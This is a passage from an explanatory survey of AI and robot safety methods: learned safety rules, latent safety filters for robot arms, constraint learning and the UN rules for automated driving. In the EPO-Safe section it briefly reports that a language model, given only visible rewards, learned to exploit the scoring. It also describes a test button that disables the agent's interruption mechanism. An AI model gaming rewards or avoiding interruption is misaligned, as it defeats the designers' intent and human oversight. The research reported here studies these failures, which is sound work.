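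ProbGuard can come with a statistical guarantee, but these tests used too few runs for it to apply. To be 95 per cent confident that a predicted probability is within 0.1 of the true one, the method would need between 185 and 1,016 driving runs, or between 530 and about 100,000 household runs. Wang and colleagues used 30 for each scenario or task. They add that no number of runs would make up for poorly chosen predicates. In the stove example, a robot that has left a full pot and one that has left an almost dry pan are in the same abstract state, so the chain gives both the same chance of trouble.

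### EPO-Safe: rules from a one-bit warning

AutoSpec and ProbGuard both need someone to supply predicates. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) introduces EPO-Safe, a method that lets a language model find its own. The model plans a sequence of actions and receives a score for the task. After each dangerous action, it also receives a one-bit warning with no explanation. After several attempts, the model compares them and writes up to 10 rules in English, which go into its prompt for the next round. The model itself is not retrained.

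Gallego used five small grid puzzles and five text scenarios, such as migrating a database, with similar hazards. In one puzzle, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. This route scores 45 points and the safe detour scores 43, but a hidden score that the model never receives gives the shortest route 35 and the detour 43. After one round, the model wrote that "entering from the north is dangerous; entering from the west is safe". With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median number of warnings in the final round was zero in every puzzle and scenario.

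The warnings were essential. In a puzzle about sailing round a track, Claude began with the best possible hidden score of 20. When it could reflect only on its visible reward, it learned to exploit the scoring, and its hidden score fell to −10 in two rounds. False warnings did less harm than might be expected. When half of all harmless steps also triggered a warning, the hidden score fell by 15 per cent on average, although it fell by 59 per cent in one puzzle. Gallego did not test missed warnings, which he expects to be worse.

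Gallego argues that learning a rule from a signal that already identifies dangerous actions is not circular, because recognising danger is easier than explaining it. A reviewer may notice that pushing the box went wrong without realising that the direction of approach matters. This is a fair point about the box. In the experiments, however, the signal came immediately and without omissions from the hidden score or the designer's own definition of danger, whereas a human reviewer would miss some dangerous actions.

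Not all of the rules give correct reasons, although Gallego says they do. In one puzzle, a button disables the mechanism that can interrupt the agent. The model learned to avoid "cell B", which keeps it off the button on that map, but the rule does not refer to interruption. Unlike the box rule, which describes a kind of action, this rule is a single entry in a deny list, and it would not apply if the button had another label on the next map.

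### Who chooses the questions

Supporters of readable rules argue that people can inspect and correct them, which is much harder with a classifier such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode. Ma and colleagues asked 10 practitioners to compare AutoSpec's rules with a language model's explanations of its own verdicts. On a five-point scale, the rules scored 4.97 for clarity and the explanations scored 3.45. For ease of improvement, the scores were 4.83 and 2.73. People can trace the effects of editing a rule, but one participant doubted that a small change to the model's prompt would leave its other decisions unaffected.

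The study is small. It shows that people find the rules easy to read, but it doesn't show that they can notice what the rules leave out. Participants saw the correct verdict alongside each explanation. Someone reading the three-question deletion rule would understand it but learn nothing about the laboratory measurements, because none of the questions covers them.

The main objection to these systems is that someone has to choose the predicates, and the rules cannot detect a hazard that the predicates don't describe. Their designers largely accept this. Ma and colleagues write that the result's quality depends on the predicate library, and Wang and colleagues leave the discovery of better predicates to future work. In EPO-Safe, the model can invent a distinction such as "from the north", but only after a warning, so somebody must already be able to recognise the harm. EPO-Safe's rules are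 also only instructions in a prompt, which the model may fail to follow, while a program enforces AutoSpec's rules.

Ma and colleagues have a partial answer. When AutoSpec cannot fix an error with any combination of existing predicates, the error shows where a new predicate is needed. If a reviewer labels the deletion of the compiled files safe and the deletion of the measurements unsafe, no rule over the three answers can fit both labels, and the designer learns that a question is missing. This works for harms that people notice and label. If nobody discovers that the measurements are gone, both runs count as safe and the rule appears correct.

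### Can a conversation have a safe set?

In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) object that most safeguards for language models judge one output at a time, although a series of individually acceptable replies can still cause harm. For example, a tutor may correct a student fairly each time and still discourage them by the tenth correction. The researchers propose borrowing the safe set from robotics, a set of states that the system must never leave.

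In their definition, the state s includes the whole conversation so far, a is the agent's next reply, and ξ stands for whatever the user and the outside world contribute. If f gives the next state, the replies the agent may choose are

A_safe(s) = {a : f(s, a, ξ) is in the safe set for every possible ξ}.

An agent that starts in the safe set and always has such a reply available will stay there. The hard part is covering every possible ξ, and how hard that is depends on what the safe set describes.

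A set that restricts only the agent's own words can satisfy the definition. Suppose a tutor may give at most three blunt corrections in any 10 replies. The state includes a count of recent blunt corrections, and a gentle reply is always available, so the tutor can obey the limit whatever the student says. This guarantees that the limit can be kept throughout the conversation, provided a program can recognise a blunt correction. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest a similar tutor whose tone must become gentler as a running score for negativity approaches its limit.

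A set that describes the user's wellbeing cannot satisfy this requirement in the same way. If the rule is that the student must not become distressed, "every possible ξ" includes a student who becomes distressed whatever the tutor says, so no reply qualifies. The aircraft proofs avoided this problem by assuming a limit on how hard the intruder could accelerate, but nobody knows a comparable limit on how people react. A designer could instead require safety only for likely reactions, but that gives a prediction, like ProbGuard's, rather than a guarantee. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest a version of this in which a second model simulates the user's next few replies before the agent speaks.

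Ramnauth and colleagues do not claim a strict guarantee for their system, the Grounded Observer. A second program scores each proposed reply before the user receives it. In their example, the user's frustration is 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is high enough to require a reply with an empathy score of at least 0.50. The observer rejects a reply that scores 0.21, and the model has to try again. A reply that scores 0.47 passes if the designer allows a tolerance of 0.05. The scores compared with this exact threshold are only estimates, and the researchers warn that the system may fail silently if its estimate of the user's feelings is wrong.

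The observer has been used for small talk, for social-skills training with autistic adults at home, and for calming upset pupils in schools. These uses are presented as demonstrations, not proof that it outperforms other methods. The school robot shows why a fixed boundary is hard to draw. An open-ended question may help a calm child but make an overwhelmed one worse, so the set of acceptable replies can shrink suddenly. Sometimes the robot should interrupt or stay silent.

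In the home deployment, Ramnauth and colleagues found that the most important safety behaviour was often to avoid starting a conversation. The robot skipped a planned session if its camera detected more than one person and its microphone picked up what seemed to be a conversation between them. Applying that rule takes two yes-or-no answers, without predicting what anyone will say next.

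## A robot and an open bag of sweets: learning the boundary of failure from images

People can tell from a photograph whether sweets have fallen out of a bag, but nobody has a formula for deciding this from the pixels. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used a classifier instead. Their robot arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any.

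Suppose the robot grips the closed end of the bag and pulls it up sharply. The sweets slide towards the opening, and soon no movement of the arm can keep them in. At that point the bag is in a doomed state. The failure set consists of the states in which sweets have spilled onto the table. The braking car's doomed states could be calculated from its speed and distance, but here the cameras cannot show where the sweets are inside the bag. Even an engineer who knew their positions would struggle to model how the gripper, the soft bag, the sweets and the table push on one another.

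### A learned simulator

The robot has one camera on its wrist and another that views the whole scene, and each records 15 images a second. A *world model* is a learned simulator that predicts what will happen next. Its *encoder* turns each image into a latent representation, and its *transition model* predicts the next representation from recent ones and a proposed action.

Nakamura and colleagues used DINOv2, an image network that other researchers had already trained, as their encoder. It divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers, for a total of 98,304 numbers per image. Unlike raw pixels, these numbers tend to be similar for images of similar things.

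The transition model learned from 1,300 recorded runs. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 a person lifted the bag without spilling anything, and in the other 150 a person spilled sweets. The spills were necessary because a world model cannot reliably predict an outcome missing from its training data.

### Training the classifier

One of the researchers then labelled the images. Once sweets are on the table they stay there, so the researcher only had to mark the frame in each run where the failure began. This took about two and a half hours, or roughly seven seconds per run.

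The classifier l is a small neural network that gives each latent representation z a score, positive for safe and negative for failed. Training adjusts it to reduce this loss:

average over safe images of max(0, δ − l(z)) + average over failed images of max(0, δ + l(z)).

The number δ is a margin. With δ = 1, a safe image that scores 0.4 adds 0.6 to the safe group's average, and one that scores 1.5 adds nothing. A failed image that scores 0.4 adds 1.4 to the failed group's average. Without the margin, a classifier could reduce the loss to zero by giving every image a score of zero. Averaging the two groups separately gives the failed images as much total weight as the safe ones, even if there are far fewer failed images.

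The classifier only detects a spill that is already visible. An image of sweets sliding inside the bag counts as safe, because none has fallen out yet.

### Finding the doomed states

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* finds doomed states by working backwards from the failure set. In continuous time it requires solving a partial differential equation of the kind that gives the method its name. For a robot that acts in separate steps, the equation is simpler:

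V(z) = min{l(z), max over actions of V(next z)}.

V(z) is the lowest score the robot will encounter from z onwards if it always chooses the safest action. Because V takes the minimum over time, good scores later cannot make up for a spill, as they could if the robot added up rewards and penalties. Because it takes the maximum over actions, a state with a dangerous option is not doomed as long as a safe option exists. A negative V marks a state as failed or doomed.

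Here is a chain of four states with invented scores. The robot can leave a resting bag where it is or pick it up by the closed end. Once it is holding the bag, it can put it down again or jerk it upwards. Once the sweets are sliding, every action leads to a spill.

| State | l | Best next state | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bag resting on the table | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2. Bag held still by its closed end | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
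| 3. Sweets sliding towards the opening | 0.4 | 4 | −0.8 |
| 4. Sweets on the table | −0.8 | 4 | −0.8 |

The calculation first sets V equal to l everywhere, then applies the equation repeatedly. State 4 keeps its value of −0.8. State 3 leads only to state 4, so its value falls to min{0.4, −0.8} = −0.8, although the classifier scores it as safe. State 2 can lead to state 3, but it can also lead back to state 1, so its value is min{0.6, max(0.9, −0.8)} = 0.6, and another round changes none of the values.

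The equation on its own has other solutions. For example, setting V to −0.8 in all four states also satisfies it, which would make even the resting bag doomed. Nakamura and colleagues avoid this by mixing in a little of the current score at every step:

V(z) = (1 − γ)l(z) + γ min{l(z), max over actions of V(next z)}.

This version has exactly one solution for any γ below 1. They use γ = 0.9999, which changes the value of state 3 only slightly, from −0.8 to −0.79988.

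The shield for the bouncing ball also worked backwards from failure, but it stored its results in a grid. A grid is impossible here, because even two values for each of the 98,304 numbers would give 2⁹⁸³⁰⁴ cells. Nakamura and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train one network that estimates V and another, the *safety policy*, that chooses the action with the highest estimated V. Both networks train on the world model's predictions, so the robot does not have to spill any more sweets. However, the world model for the bag predicts only one outcome for each action, so the calculation leaves out less likely outcomes.

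### Switching to the safety policy

The estimate of V and the safety policy together form a *latent safety filter*, a shield that works on latent representations. Another controller, the *task policy*, proposes each action. The world model predicts the next latent representation, and the filter allows the action if the estimated V of that representation is above a threshold. Otherwise the safety policy takes over for that step. In theory the threshold could be zero, but the researchers used 0.3 on the real robot to allow for errors and delays.

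Suppose the robot is holding the bag still and the task policy proposes jerking it upwards. The predicted next state is state 3, where V is −0.8, so the safety policy puts the bag down instead. A filter that used the classifier's score of 0.4 would have allowed the jerk.

A person can act as the task policy. When someone controlled the arm by hand, the filter overrode a sharp upward pull on the closed end and slowed a side-to-side movement without stopping it. It did not interfere when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

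The switch happens at the last moment and gives full control to a policy whose only aim is safety. Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, warn that these abrupt changes can make the robot worse at its task. They propose smaller corrections, but find that the usual training produces values of V unsuited to them. One reason is that reinforcement learning trains only on the safety policy's actions, so its estimates are inaccurate for the task policy's actions, which the filter has to correct.

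### A car whose doomed states are known

Nobody can calculate the true doomed states for the bag, so Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car. The car's state has only three numbers, so a conventional grid calculation can find all the doomed states. The car moves at a constant 1 metre per second, can turn at up to 1.25 radians per second, and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so a car heading for the obstacle's centre is doomed once it is within about 52 centimetres of the obstacle's edge.

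The latent filter received only images and the car's heading. It learned from 2,000 runs of random driving, with labels from the simulator. The researchers compared the sign of the filter's V with the grid solution across positions and headings. For reference, they trained another filter that received the car's exact state and the true failure set.

| Share of all states | Latent filter | Filter with exact state |
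|---|---|---|
| Safe, judged safe | 75.9% | 77.1% |
| Unsafe, judged safe (false negative) | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Safe, judged unsafe (false positive) | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Unsafe, judged unsafe | 21.7% | 20.9% |

The latent filter's F1 score was 0.984, compared with 0.987 for the filter with the exact state. These scores measure how well each filter identifies safe states, which make up more than three-quarters of the total. The same results give the latent filter an F1 of about 0.95 for identifying unsafe states. It missed roughly 1.4 per cent of the unsafe states, fewer than the other filter, but blocked more of the safe ones.

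Besides recognising states from which failure is unavoidable, the safety policy has to steer away in time. The latent filter's policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where the exact solution guarantees an escape, and the policy with the exact state did so from 246.

The result depended on the training data covering every kind of movement. When the researchers removed right turns from the data, the filter classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. This error made the filter too cautious, but missing data can also make a filter too permissive.

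### Blocks on a crowded table

In the next simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks, but it failed if either fell over. A ban on contact would have blocked harmless actions. In one recorded run, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

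The task policy was trained with a penalty for knocking over red blocks, but it still did so in 18 of 50 runs (36 per cent) with random starting positions. The latent filter reduced this to 10 runs (20 per cent) and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 per cent. With so few runs, part of the fall in failures could be due to chance.

The researchers also tried SQRL, an earlier method that estimates each action's risk of future failure and rejects actions above a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.1, the robot knocked over a block in 28 per cent of runs and left 4 per cent unfinished. Lowering the limit to 0.05 reduced failures to 22 per cent but left 70 per cent of runs unfinished.

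### Fifteen lifts with the real bag

For the hardware trials, the researchers wanted a task policy that would often spill sweets. They trained one on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. Without the seal, the same movements cause spills.

The researchers counted 15 successful grasps with the filter and 15 without, and treated even one fallen sweet as a failure. The unfiltered robot spilled sweets in 11 runs (about 73 per cent) and the filtered robot in 4 (about 27 per cent), a relative reduction of 63.6 per cent, which is the figure the paper reports. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in 30, but the filtered robot's true failure rate could be from about 11 to 52 per cent (Wilson's method, 95 per cent confidence).

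Spills were also smaller with the filter. The unfiltered robot often lost about 85 per cent of the bag, whereas three of the four filtered failures spilled a single sweet and the fourth spilled 24 per cent. A second task policy, trained on good demonstrations, spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not noticeably hinder a competent controller.

### Facts that the latent representation leaves out

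Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfectly solved V would guarantee only that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". Their actual filter offers no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the estimate of V can all contain errors.

The representation can lack a fact because the camera cannot detect it. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter that used an ordinary camera failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it prevented overheating in every trial.

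Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on the ordinary camera's latent representations, and it labelled 87 per cent of images correctly. This figure overstates how well it told safe images from unsafe ones, because most of the images were safe. Its average accuracy over the two classes was only 63 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

A camera can show a spill once it happens, but may not show that one is about to happen. In another test, the robot tipped an opaque bottle of rice. Half the training runs had used an empty bottle, which looked the same on camera as a full one. The world model rated a spill as unlikely for more than half of the movements that caused one. After the researchers added a touch sensor to the gripper, it made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

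The encoder can also discard something that is plainly visible in the images. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, a program steers a ball through a maze that contains a movable block. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. A classifier using the world model's latent representation gave the same verdict on both scenes in every pair. The encoder had lost the block, and no classifier can recover a difference that its input does not contain, just as no rule over three yes-or-no answers could separate the coding agent's two deletions.

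Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised the share of pairs the classifier separated to only 10 per cent. A separate encoder trained on the safety labels alone raised it to 86 per cent. To compare the designs fairly, the researchers ranked 598 known hazards by each classifier's score and set that classifier's threshold at the eleventh-lowest score. This procedure, called *conformal calibration*, limits misses to about 2 per cent of new hazards of the same kind.

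With that limit in place, the filter on the world model's representation refused 30 per cent of safe actions, and the filter with its own encoder refused 16 per cent. The overall limit also hid a weakness in the first filter, which still accepted 15 per cent of the hazards caused by the block, while the second accepted 3 per cent. In full runs, the ball reached 39 per cent of its goals with the first filter and 72 per cent with the second, but it touched a wall in 1 per cent of runs with the first and 6 per cent with the second.

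### What a finite set of labels leaves open

Even if a latent representation contained every relevant fact, a finite set of labels would not determine where the boundary lies between the labelled examples. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives the example of a robot on a five-by-five grid, where the learner does not know which cells are unsafe. Each cell may be safe or unsafe, so there are 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 possible sets of unsafe cells.

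The learner then receives four demonstrations by an expert who takes the shortest safe path. Every cell on these paths must be safe. The four paths cover 17 cells and leave 8 unknown, so 2⁸ = 256 unsafe sets still fit.

Shorter paths that the expert did not take provide more information. If a shorter path to the same goal had been safe, the expert would have taken it, so at least one cell on it must be unsafe. Chou and colleagues listed all such paths, and only 3 of the 256 sets were consistent with them.

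| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the safe paths | Sets that also fit the inferred unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

More demonstrations of this kind cannot eliminate any of the last three possibilities, because two cells remain in doubt and every informative shortcut that crosses one also crosses the other. The learner can conclude that at least one of the two cells is unsafe, but not which one, or whether both are.

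Chou and colleagues also prove a more general limit. If the robot moves at most Δx per step, safe demonstrations can identify unsafe states only within Δx of the edge of the unsafe set. A path that goes deeper must first cross that outer layer, and the learner cannot tell which states made the path unsafe.

The gap is far wider with images, because the labelled frames are a tiny fraction of the images a camera could produce. Two classifiers can classify every labelled frame the same way and still differ on a new one. How the new frame is classified then depends on the training method and on which images the encoder represents as similar. With a good encoder the classification may be correct, but we can't confirm that from the labels alone.

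### Inferring constraints from safe behaviour

Learning from safe demonstrations, known as *inverse constraint learning*, is attractive when failures are too dangerous or expensive to record. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that in the ideal case this approach recovers the failure set together with the states from which failure is unavoidable.

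An expert who always avoids the failure set must also avoid every state from which failure is unavoidable. The rules "never hit a tree" and "never get into a position where you must hit a tree" therefore produce the same best behaviour, and we cannot tell from safe demonstrations alone which rule the expert was following.

The learned rule may then be wrong for a different machine. At 20 metres per second, drivers of the braking car would stay more than 50 metres from a stopped lorry. A vehicle that brakes half as hard needs 90 metres, so a rule learned from the car would let it get much too close. The Skittles method is better here, because "sweets on the table" is the failure set for any robot arm, and only V has to change.

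More recent work tries to learn more from each demonstration. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses the starting points and goals for which an expert's demonstration should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. Its tests included a simulated quadcopter with a 12-component state and a real robot arm with seven joints. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) also tries to learn constraints without recorded failures.

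### Unfamiliar inputs

Nakamura and colleagues trained their filter on red Skittles bags on a wooden table. They then tested it with other bags and a different background by replaying a movement that normally causes a spill. The filter prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a red bag on a black cloth. But the robot spilled the sweets from bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms. With the Classic bag, the filter started to intervene too late.

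The M&Ms bags were stiffer and more papery. The researchers suggest the encoder treated all the bags similarly, which helped when only the colour changed. The transition model had no data on how a stiffer bag moves, so a correct label for the current image was not enough to predict the spill.

World models can also make implausibly safe predictions about unfamiliar situations. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on car data that never included a forbidden area. When they simulated driving into that area, the predicted image showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter based on this model would learn to treat the dangerous action as harmless.

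Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks on the same data to predict the next latent representation. The predictions tend to be similar where there was plenty of data and to differ elsewhere. UNISafe counts a difference above a threshold as a failure in itself, so V also becomes negative in states from which the robot can't avoid unfamiliar situations. Seo and colleagues chose the threshold by measuring how much the predictions differed on familiar runs kept out of training.

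In a simulated test, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The outcome percentages are shares of 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

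UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that the ordinary latent filter allowed, but it intervened about five times as often. It also lowered the failure rate on a real robot that replayed 50 recordings of collapsing Jenga towers. One in five simulated runs still failed, which is a lot, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in situations the method classes as familiar.

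Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show how this can happen. They trained a world model on normal driving, then added a slippery patch that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's networks had learned from the same normal data, so they made similar wrong predictions. Their disagreement never reached the threshold, and the car hit an obstacle. In a simulated task with a robot arm, UNISafe had the opposite problem. It often classed ordinary states as unfamiliar, and the robot stalled.

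Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the encoder's latent representation of the next image. If recent errors have been large, their filter searches a wider region around the next prediction and uses the lowest V it finds there. In the slippery patch, the error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time.

They also ran 480 hardware trials in which an arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The trials compared four filters on recordings of successful and failed throws. When the world model received delayed images, the best of the other filters rescued half as many failed throws as theirs did. But their method can react to an error only after observing it, and it gives no formal guarantee of safety. It also wouldn't help with the wax, whose temperature shows in neither the prediction nor the next ordinary image.

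### One image as the rule

The filters described so far use a fixed definition of failure, and changing it means retraining V. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the constraint while the robot is in use, by supplying one image of an outcome to avoid. For a robot that sweeps chocolates across a table, the image could show chocolates in the area that should stay clear.

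AnySafe replaces the classifier's score with a measure of how different the current image is from the forbidden one. Similarity between raw latent representations is a poor measure of this difference, so Agrawal and colleagues train another network, the *projector*, to keep only the features that matter for the constraint. During training, any image from the world model's data can serve as the forbidden one, and the network that estimates V receives that image as an extra input. A calibrated threshold determines how close a match counts as failure.

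AnySafe was tested on the simulated car with 50 different forbidden images and compared with a latent filter trained for one fixed obstacle. Its F1 score for identifying safe states was 0.971, compared with 0.980 for the fixed filter, but it misclassified 8.2 per cent of unsafe states as safe, twice the fixed filter's 4.1 per cent. AnySafe's safety policy did slightly better than the fixed filter's, avoiding failure from 92.4 per cent of starting states where escape was possible, against 90.8 per cent. Without the projector, AnySafe misclassified 48 per cent of unsafe states as safe.

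On the real robot, the researchers replayed 30 sweeping movements, each with its own forbidden image. With AnySafe, the chocolates were too close to the forbidden area less than 2 per cent of the time. Three fixed filters, each trained for a different area, did worse because many of the new areas did not match any of the three. In a separate test, AnySafe recognised a forbidden area between two of the areas the fixed filters were trained for, but none of those filters did.

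A single image is even more ambiguous than a set of labels. A photograph of chocolates in a corner could mean "keep this corner clear", "keep the chocolates together" or "do not leave chocolates on the table". AnySafe uses the image as a constraint on location because Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector on 300 runs labelled with the positions of the objects. A user who meant something else would need a projector trained on different labels. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the forbidden image comes from the data used to train the world model, so the method may not work for a hazard absent from that data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) explores constraints given in words, with which a user could at least specify the intended meaning.

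## Driverless cars: from test scenarios to a general legal standard

AnySafe lets a user show a robot a picture of the outcome to avoid, but nobody could supply a picture of everything a driverless car should avoid on public roads. Regulators still have to decide whether the car is safe enough to carry passengers there. They have traditionally approved vehicles using fixed tests with a pass mark, such as stopping from a given speed within a given distance. The closest equivalent for automated driving is *scenario-based approval*, in which the manufacturer shows that the car can handle a catalogue of traffic situations.

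Engineers usually describe a scenario at three levels of detail. They start with a sentence, such as "a vehicle from the next lane cuts in ahead". They then give each quantity a range, for example a closing speed of up to 20 metres per second and a gap of 5 to 60 metres. Finally, they choose exact values, because each test needs them. The tests therefore cover only some of the combinations within those ranges. For this reason, the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), combine traffic scenarios with an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

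### Hazards missing from the catalogue

Testing more values doesn't help with a situation the catalogue leaves out. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with this problem. It covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken but the design does not suit the situation, as happened with the landing software at Warsaw.

The standard classifies scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous. Developers can deal with a known hazardous scenario by improving the car or keeping it away from places where the scenario occurs. An unknown hazardous scenario is one that nobody has yet thought of or come across. Developers have to reduce both kinds until the remaining risk is acceptable. They look for unknown hazards by analysing the design, varying simulations and driving on real roads.

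A scenario-based test can cover only known scenarios, so a perfect score is no evidence about unknown ones. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how often something new will turn up. If engineers sort N recorded events into types, and n₁ of those types occurred exactly once, the chance that the next event belongs to a new type is about n₁/N. With 100,000 events and 200 types that occurred once, that chance is about one in 500. The estimate doesn't indicate how dangerous the new event will be, and it depends on how finely the engineers divide events into types.

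### The cut-in rule in Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 replaces some of the catalogue's points with formulas. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates within its lane. Wagner, a transport researcher at the German Aerospace Centre, describes this as essentially level 3 automation, in which the driver may look away from the road but must take over on request. The regulation applies to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated. According to MarkLines, the original text limited the system to 60 km/h. An amendment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h.

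In the text that Lexploria reproduces, the regulation sets the minimum distance to the vehicle ahead as the car's speed multiplied by a time gap. At 60 km/h the gap is 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres. Another driver can cut into that space at any moment, and no automated car could avoid every collision that might follow. The regulation therefore has to specify which collisions the car must avoid.

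It does so using the *time to collision*, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. *Test Scenarios*, a page from Germany's vehicle approval authority, explains that the measurement applies when the other vehicle has moved more than 30 centimetres into the lane. If the closing speed is v metres per second, the car must avoid the collision when

time to collision > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

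Multiplying both sides by v turns this into a distance:

gap > 0.35v + v²/12.

This is the braking inequality again, with a reaction time of 0.35 seconds, a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, and the closing speed in place of the car's own speed.

| Closing speed | Minimum time to collision | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
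| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 1.60 s | 24.0 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 108 km/h when a van cuts in at 72 km/h, so the gap closes at 10 metres per second. If the van is 15 metres ahead, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds and the car must avoid it. If the van is only 10 metres ahead, the time is 1 second and the rule does not require the car to avoid a crash. In that case, a car that reacts after 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared would hit the van at a relative speed of about 4.7 metres per second (17 km/h).

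A car that brakes harder could still avoid the van. At 8 metres per second squared, it would need only 9.75 metres. The inequality reflects both the physics and what the drafters thought they could reasonably demand of every car. UN experts were still discussing the terms in the formula in 2020, according to session reports on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs.

The rule also requires that the van hold its speed and that its sideways movement have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the moment of measurement. If the van brakes as it enters the lane, the formula does not apply. For conditions that its specific rules do not cover, Regulation 157 requires the car to reduce the risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

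An annex offers models of such a driver as guidance. In one of them, the driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after recognising the danger and takes another 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, this driver needs about 17 metres from the moment of recognition. This distance can't be compared directly with the 11.8 metres in the table, because the driver may recognise the danger before the van is 30 centimetres into the lane.

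### The rules of June 2026

Regulation 157 uses the careful driver as the standard for situations its formulas do not cover. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules that make this driver the main standard for automated driving in general. The rules cover level 3 systems and above and do not prescribe fixed test procedures, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

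The forum adopted two parallel texts because countries regulate cars in different ways. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve a vehicle before it goes on sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. This regulation becomes binding in a country only through that country's own legislation.

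By December 2026, neither text had changed what a driverless car in California must do. The United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice for Regulation 185 on 30 July that gives countries six months to object. The regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do, so it should take effect at the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would take effect in about a month.

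The draft global regulation's central requirement is that an automated driving system (ADS) must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes some of the more specific duties, including that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and that the system must try to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The draft sets no numerical thresholds for these duties.

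The manufacturer has to show that it meets them in a *safety case*, a structured set of claims supported by arguments and evidence. The safety case first defines the conditions in which the car will operate, such as road types, weather and speed limits. For motorway driving, it might include the claim that the car does not enter closed lanes. The argument could be that the car detects cones and closure signs, checks a map of planned roadworks, and leaves the motorway if the two don't match. The evidence would be results from simulations, test tracks and real roads, with reasons to believe the simulations are realistic. The authority can question any step and ask for more tests.

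The manufacturer also needs a *safety management system*, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from early design until the last car leaves the road. According to draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, auditors of these procedures look for things such as a written safety policy, clear responsibilities, training plans and channels for reporting concerns. The audit provides evidence that a company is well run, and therefore more likely to find hazards, but it cannot show that the company has found any particular one.

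Scenarios are still used, but now as part of the evidence for the safety case. An annex to Regulation 185 still lists the behaviour of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. UN experts have also set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If manufacturers share this information, a hazard that one company finds on the road could become a known scenario for the rest.

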